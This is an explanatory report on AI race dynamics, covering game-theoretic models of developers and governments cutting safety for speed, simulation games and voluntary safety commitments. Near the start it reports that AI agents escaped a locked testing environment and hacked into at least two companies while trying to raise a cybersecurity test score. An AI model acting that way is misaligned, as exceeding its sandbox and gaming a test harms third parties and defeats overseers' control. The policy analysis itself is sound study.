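# Cooperative and uncooperative strategies for AI safety among developers and governments

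## What counts as cooperating on AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or acting against the intentions of the people running them. Much of the work falls to frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies compete for customers, staff and computing power. None of them can make a rival's models safe, yet an accident at one can hurt people everywhere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least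 two other companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

Governments have power over the developers in their own countries. They can legislate, sue, fund research or leave the companies alone. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers who sponsored three American state laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". Governments are also rivals of one another, especially the United States and China, and officials in both countries treat a lead in AI as a matter of national power. A lead here means the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

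### How competition can wear safety down

Testing a model takes time, and a company that finds a problem may have to delay or abandon the release. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by researchers at OpenAI, describes what happens when several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains most. When one company reduces its safety work to move faster, its expected position improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to do the same. After a few rounds, the companies are in roughly the same positions as before, but all of them are building riskier systems. A race, in this sense, is a contest in which being first is worth so much that competitors give up safety for speed.

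The argument assumes that developers benefit from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that this may not hold, since a latecomer can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they argue that regulators, courts and customers penalize those companies for failures, which deters them from compromising on safety in the same way. These pressures are weaker in AI, they argue, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

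States face a slightly different pressure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on the economics of highly capable AI, models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a country that stands still while its rival advances becomes less secure, even if its own systems are getting safer, and fear of this drives the contest. If safety work slows progress, both countries cut it towards the least they can accept. The US Treasury followed this logic when it responded to talk of a slowdown in September 2026, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

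### Cooperative and uncooperative strategies

A cooperative strategy means accepting a disadvantage or a risk for shared safety, expecting rivals to do the same. An uncooperative strategy means pursuing safety by outpacing, constraining, threatening or compelling others without their agreement. Both are attempts to make AI safer, and neither term implies praise or blame. A company that quietly drops its tests to beat a more careful competitor to market follows neither strategy. It defects, taking a private advantage while others bear the burden of cooperating.

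Developers can cooperate in this sense and still compete fiercely. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes a paper by Askell and colleagues, says that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". Two companies that hold to the same standard of testing no longer compete on the level of safety, but they can still compete over price, customers and the quality of their models.

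Obeying a law differs from cooperating, because a developer that runs a test to avoid a fine need not expect anything of its rivals. The strategy is the legislature's, and it is uncooperative towards the developer because it relies on compulsion. Law can still make cooperation easier. OpenAI gives the example of the European Union's rules against lead in electronics. Once manufacturers had to use lead-free solder to sell there, a competitor that kept using lead posed little threat to those that had switched.

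Some requests for regulation are cooperative. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival developers, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. People who sign such a statement are offering to accept a limit alongside their competitors. Any resulting law would also bind companies whose staff never asked for one, but the signatures commit no employer to anything in the meantime.

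Collusion is harder to separate from cooperation, because the two can look identical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a study of dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, with price-fixing as the classic case. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a failure to cooperate, and that customers welcome it. So if two developers agree to release their models later, one has to ask whether the delay gave the public safer models, gave the developers higher prices, or did both.

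A developer can also act safely without cooperating with anyone. Carmakers fit brakes because nobody would buy a car without them, and a developer may likewise test a model because its customers insist or because its managers think it would be wrong not to. If a company would take the same precautions knowing that its rivals would not, it is being careful rather than cooperating, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it would. Cooperation is also hard to identify because, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, companies invest in safety to varying degrees, they can fall short without meaning to, and a loosely worded agreement may leave nobody sure whether a partner has broken it.

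In this report, "cooperative strategies" refers to how developers and governments behave towards one another. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, used the phrase differently in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), an essay about how people who campaign and do research on AI safety should behave towards the rest of society. He argued that this community tends to gather money, influence and control over information, that outsiders push back against this whatever the motive, and that the community should put more effort into legitimacy.

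### Two games

Arguments about these strategies draw heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two simple games are especially common, and people who disagree about AI policy often have different ones in mind.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) credits the game itself to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. For two AI developers, "cooperate" here means finishing the safety tests before release, and "defect" means skipping them. Each table cell gives developer A's payoff, then developer B's, and a higher number is better.

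| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising to cooperate does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise even if certain that the other would keep it.

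The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms thought that social theorists had neglected this game in favour of its more melodramatic cousin, and Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave it these payoffs:

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
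| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B cooperates, A now gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, so the game has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Which one the players reach depends on what each believes the other will do. With these numbers, A should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that B will cooperate is above three in four.

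Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating, while developers in a stag hunt need good reason to believe that the other side is holding back. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and supposes that after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. If both players cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on, each can expect a total of 7.5. A player who always defects against a partner with that policy can expect only 7, because it gains an advantage for one round but loses all later cooperation. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the advantage of defecting returns. Repetition is therefore a poor remedy in a race that one side might win outright, leaving no later rounds.

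Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, models capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

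A philosophy teacher writing on the forum LessWrong argued in 2026 that whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the risk of catastrophe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* supposes that if neither side builds an AI far more capable than people, both get 0. A side that builds one alone gains W if the system does what its makers intend and loses D if it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. The expected value of building alone is therefore (1 − p)W − pD, which is positive, and so tempting, only if p is below W/(W + D). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although a worse loss means each side must be surer that the other will hold back before doing so itself.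 The argument's weak point is p, because a government that thinks the danger is small is still tempted to build, however alarmed its rival may be.

A race can also pose no dilemma within a single round. In each round of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players received 2 each if both were unsafe and 1 each if both were safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, since both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, where two safe players can expect 59 each and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Two safe players therefore have the higher expected payoff once the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent.

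The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result with a richer model of two profit-seeking companies. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the companies will end up in.

### Four hard cases

Two rivals that test each other's models for dangerous behaviour are cooperating, as long as each exposes its failures because the other does the same.

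Companies in allied countries that coordinate to stay ahead of China are racing China, but they may be cooperating with one another if they give something up for safety and not only to keep their lead.

A company that pauses alone practises unilateral restraint. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-ins had forced the company to pause its model training. Such a pause becomes cooperative if the company starts it expecting rivals to follow.

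A government that cuts off a rival's supply of advanced chips is acting uncooperatively, whatever it calls the measure. Whether this makes anyone safer depends largely on how that government and its companies use the time they gain.

As the allied companies show, "cooperative" and "uncooperative" describe relationships, so one actor can follow both kinds of strategy at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has done this. His long essay on the risks of AI argued that democracies must outpace autocracies while still moving carefully, and its remedies included controls on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In the summer of 2026, as the programmer Willison (2026) recorded, he called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's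 model. In September, Fudenberg and Koh note, he advocated pacing the frontier, and the heads of rival American companies soon voiced support. He was proposing restraint to some competitors while trying to deny chips and model outputs to others. These positions are consistent, but the competitors facing denial have less reason to trust a later offer of restraint.

Cooperation does not always make AI safer. Developers could all keep to a standard that is too weak, or slow down together while a less careful outsider catches up. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the profits of established firms. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that cooperation in general can harm those it leaves out, and adds that it often succeeds through coercion, such as punishing cheats. Uncooperative strategies also vary in their effects.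 A law may stop a dangerous release that no voluntary promise would have stopped, while a threat may provoke the race it was meant to prevent.

Two questions therefore have to be answered with evidence. What has cooperation on AI safety achieved, and with what drawbacks? Under what conditions would outrunning, constraining, threatening or compelling rivals work better?

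## When cooperation pays in models of an AI race

A developer that slows down to test an AI system is betting that its rivals will do something similar. Formal models of an AI race represent companies or governments as a few players, each with a short list of choices, and assign a number to every outcome. These models cannot predict what a real company will do, but they can show which features of a race make restraint sensible. Several of their results are counterintuitive.

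### Five factors and a threshold of trust

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to one term in a game where two companies choose between cooperating and defecting.

| Factor | Term in the game | Helps cooperation when it is |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the probability that the other company cooperates | higher |
| Shared upside | R, the payoff when both cooperate | higher |
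| Low exposure | S, the payoff from cooperating alone | higher |
| Low advantage | T, the payoff from defecting alone | lower |
| Shared downside | P, the payoff when both defect | lower |

A company that cooperates gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. A company that defects gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when

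pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Collecting terms gives p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S). A company gains R − T by returning cooperation and loses P − S by cooperating with a defector. If both differences are positive, the company should cooperate when p is greater than (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

Suppose, purely for illustration, that R = 4, S = −2, T = 3 and P = 0. Compared with defecting, the company loses 2 by cooperating if the other side defects and gains 1 if the other side cooperates, so it should cooperate only if p exceeds 2/3. Now suppose the company loses less by cooperating alone, perhaps because customers will wait for a well-tested model. If S rises to −0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. If S is instead still −2 but T rises to 5, R − T is negative. The stag hunt has then become a prisoner's dilemma, and the company does better by defecting whatever the value of p.

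Outside pressure can change these payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that liability for harm lowers both T and P, while customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S. A close contest raises T, because a little time saved on testing may decide who comes first. A company that thinks its systems are safer than they are will see more advantage in defecting, and cautious rivals who know this will trust it less.

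Trust, or the loss of it, can also be mutual: if one company visibly trusts another more or less than before, the other has reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can keep a misunderstanding from starting escalating retaliation.

They also note an exception in anti-coordination games. Suppose mutual defection would be a disaster, with P = −10, while R = 4, S = −2 and T = 5. The inequality reverses, and the company should cooperate only if p is *below* 8/9. A company that is nearly certain its rival will cooperate does better by defecting, because the rival's cooperation already prevents the disaster.

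### How much safety to give up for speed

Real developers choose how much testing to do, not just whether to test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

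A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than seeing a rival win, is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

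Adding teams reduces safety in this equilibrium, because a team that will probably lose gains little by keeping its own system safe. Greater enmity also reduces safety. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
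|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both teams are strong.

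These results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding competitors can reduce the danger, because they are less likely to all be weak. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when both μ and enmity are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public knowledge and 78 per cent with private knowledge.

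### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead allows for luck in research. Two states race for a powerful military technology, and the one that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to. A state that outperforms its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small advantage turns into victory. When m is 0, each state has an even chance. When m is 6, a state with an advantage of 0.1, which it could get by giving up a tenth of its possible precautions, wins about 65 per cent of the time.

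Only part of the earlier result holds after this change. Not knowing anyone's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but public information is now riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. The crossover is at m = 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. Public information leads rivals to compete less if they find that they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they find that they are close. As luck becomes more important, cutting safety does less to help a state win, so closely matched rivals that can see each other's position become much more careful.

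The model also covers races in which the eventual loser runs dangerous tests too. Both states then spend less on safety, because each pays for all of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have calmed that race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 instead revealed a close contest and prompted President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are too few to test the model.

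The finding complicates advice to build trust through openness. In the five-factor game, trust is a belief about whether a rival will hold back, while the information in these races is about the rival's capabilities. An outside test of a company's model could reveal both how capable the company is and whether it will hold back. Secrecy can also do harm. Gan (2026) reports in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

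### When better safety leads to more risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. At each point, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait until it understands it better. More capable versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

Whether a wide gap between rivals is safe depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because it has no other way to win, and the risk to both falls if it catches up. A lead therefore does not in itself make a race safer, which matters for the argument that a careful country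 should stay ahead. A gap can also give the rivals something to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that forgoes a dangerous one.

The same model produces what economists call risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. As an invented example, suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 2 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. It chooses the modest system because 20 per cent is too much. Researchers then halve the powerful system's chance of disaster to 10 per cent, and the state decides the extra power is worth the risk. Their work has raised the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. If they then cut it to 1 per cent, everyone is safer than at the start. In the model, too, once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the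 total risk.

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lets users explore a related model. It starts from a breakthrough, known to everyone, that makes many but not all AI systems act according to human values with little loss of performance. The question is whether this makes the world safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough by itself, and that people also need to think about how companies and governments will use it.

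This suggests that safety research does the most good when something else, such as an agreement or a law, stops developers from using the whole gain to move faster. It is not a reason to stop the research.

### Races that last many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of rounds. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which has a cost c, or UNSAFE, which has no cost and makes it s times as fast. Every round brings a benefit b, and the first developer to finish all W rounds wins a far larger prize B. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p_r. In each round, others may also discover its unsafe conduct, with probability p_fo, and it then earns nothing for that round. The paper simulates 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better.

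In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and each gets half the prize B, or B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each can expect (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) per round. Both do better by being safe if p_r is greater than 1 − 1/s.

The population does not necessarily settle on what is best for everyone. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. Playing safe wins it half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Playing unsafe wins it the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Unsafe play therefore wins three times as much on average, and s times as fast, but only with probability 1 − p_r. As a result, safe play spreads only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

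If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers play safe without any enforcement. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they play unsafe even though all of them would gain from safety, so enforcement helps. Below 33 per cent, unsafe play gives developers a higher average payoff, and Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would do harm.

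The model also includes conditional cooperators, who play safe in the first round and then copy their rival's last move. A short race leaves little time for retaliation, so this strategy leaves both thresholds unchanged and does no better than always playing safe.

In a very long race, the benefit of each round matters more than the distant prize, and developers can become too cautious. For example, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and an even chance in each round that unsafe play is discovered, safe play outperforms unsafe play even when disaster is very unlikely. Yet two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones as long as the risk of disaster is below a third. In such conditions, Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

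That advice depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. The paper reports similar results when a setback hits every competitor, but its measure of welfare still excludes people outside the race. A government that included harm to the public would require precautions at much lower levels of risk.

The pattern of contacts between developers also matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on networks. Unsafe play became much rarer when a few developers had many connections and most had few, but almost nothing changed when every developer had the same number. This suggests that a regulator might achieve a lot by influencing a few central companies.

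Real people take more risks than the payoffs justify. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk of ruin was 90 per cent. Falling behind made them more likely to do so, as it does the capable laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran this kind of race with language models as the players and found their policies more extreme than people's. Under the rules it describes, unsafe play is tempting partly because a company that finishes behind keeps its earnings and faces no risk of ruin, however recklessly it has played. In a race where one developer's disaster could harm everybody, a loser would have no such protection.

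### Whether to accelerate

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, each country loses c, which represents catastrophic risk.

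If one country accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline, the first country gains g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better odds and loses c. When g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When c is greater than g, holding back together is also an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching it.

With these payoffs, the condition from the five-factor game is that a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than g/c. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that g is 2. If c is 3, that chance must be above two-thirds. If c is 10, it only has to be above 20 per cent.

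Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice, and it accelerates to improve its odds of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with a different model, in which competitors race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". In both models, fear of disaster cannot restrain a player that believes it cannot affect whether the disaster happens. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, which could give each country reason to believe that the other is holding back.

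The model can also run over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is likely to be far off and careful development has a high payoff in the meantime. With g still at 2 and c at 1, the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, two countries that commit to a fixed pace can both hold back as long as the baseline payoff is at least 0.11 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. The required difference rises to 1 if the chance is 50 per cent, so cooperation needs more support from other sources as AGI gets closer.

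Gan's model from November 2026 covers three companies' progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable, it takes 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Requiring each company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, while leaving them free to race, lowers the chance only from 75 to 54 per cent.

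Restraint by one company achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would advance all the others, so each would bear all the danger it added. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

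The precision of these figures is misleading. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing companies behave as they do in that example. The model estimates how much a common rule would help if the scenario were right, but it is not independent evidence for the scenario. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model can reproduce the behaviour the example assumes.

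### People playing the race

In simulation games, people make the decisions that equations determine in the models. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies, usually firms such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, the teams commit to policies and research spending without seeing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice. Most sessions had between 8 and 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

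Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Teams playing companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then neglected it in their own research. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and signed agreements with strong verification.

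These are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They had built *Intelligence Rising* largely to teach people about the dangers of a race, and they gave the teams victory conditions to pursue. A session that ends the same day gives players little reason to protect their reputations. Abraham and colleagues note that rational players defect from the beginning in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The games are better evidence of how agreements can fail than of how often they would fail.

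### Assumptions that nobody has measured

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, greater enmity never makes a race safer, and this result does not depend on precise values. Most of the other conclusions can reverse when a single number changes, and researchers have had to assume those numbers.

For example, the effect of enforcing safety depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners. Suppose the risk of disaster in Han and colleagues' model of a short race is 50 per cent. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, enforcement increases welfare as the model measures it. If they are three times as fast, the lower threshold for risk rises to 67 per cent, and enforcement reduces welfare. A regulator that did not know the speed advantage could not tell whether enforcement would help or harm.

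Decisiveness is just as uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how confident scientists are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the race became faster and more secretive. Publishing what each AI developer can do probably makes the AI race safer if AI development resembles the earlier period, but could make the race more dangerous if it resembles the later one.

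Being first may not even be worthwhile, as Abraham and colleagues accept and Askell and colleagues did before them. If it isn't, B would be larger than A in the RAND model, and neither country would have any reason to accelerate.

That model also assumes that both countries consider a catastrophe equally harmful. Suppose g is 2, and one country puts the harm at 10 while its rival puts it at 1. The rival would accelerate whatever it expected the first country to do, and once the first country understood this, it would accelerate too.

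## Voluntary safety promises and whether they are kept

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. Since 2023, governments have collected many such promises from AI developers. In a stag hunt, a believable promise may be enough to make developers hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma the promise changes nothing unless breaking it harms the developer.

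### How a promise can work without penalties

The usual penalty for breaking a voluntary safety promise is damage to the company's reputation. Customers, employees and journalists can compare what a company does with what it promised, and a company that breaks its word may lose sales or staff. Even a modest loss makes breaking a promise less attractive, but only if outsiders can find out what the company did.

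Developers also learn from a joint promise what their rivals regard as normal. A safety team that wants two more weeks for testing can argue that competitors have agreed to run the same tests. Under voluntary promises, companies can try out a practice before legislators decide whether to require it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies pilot different approaches and harmonise them across countries with different legal systems.

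They also describe how such measures fail. A company can refuse to join, join and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot check. Its promise may still give the impression that it is taking serious action. Vague wording makes this easier, because nobody can prove that a company has failed to "advance privacy", and without a deadline a company can delay indefinitely without breaking its promise. Some signatories also promise what they were going to do anyway. Keeping such a promise requires no sacrifice, so rivals learn little from it about how those signatories would behave if restraint put them at a disadvantage.

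### What companies and governments have promised

Seven companies made the first major set of promises to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them. They also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to problems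 such as climate change and cancer.

The promises had large gaps. Wang and colleagues record that the July version covered only models more powerful than any model then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without being bound by the promises. Nobody defined how much red-teaming was enough, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies.

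Governments also made promises to one another. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 29 of them, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop safety policies in their own countries. The declaration called on developers to be more transparent but did not bind them.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most demanding promises of the series, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that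 level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model that it could not keep below that level.

The next summit, in Paris, gave more attention to economic opportunity. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In his speech at the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

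In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that was largely about spreading the benefits of AI. Developers there promised to share aggregate data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages, but neither promise concerned catastrophic risk. Safety was prominent again by November 2026. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, governments accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

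### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Unclear wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements.

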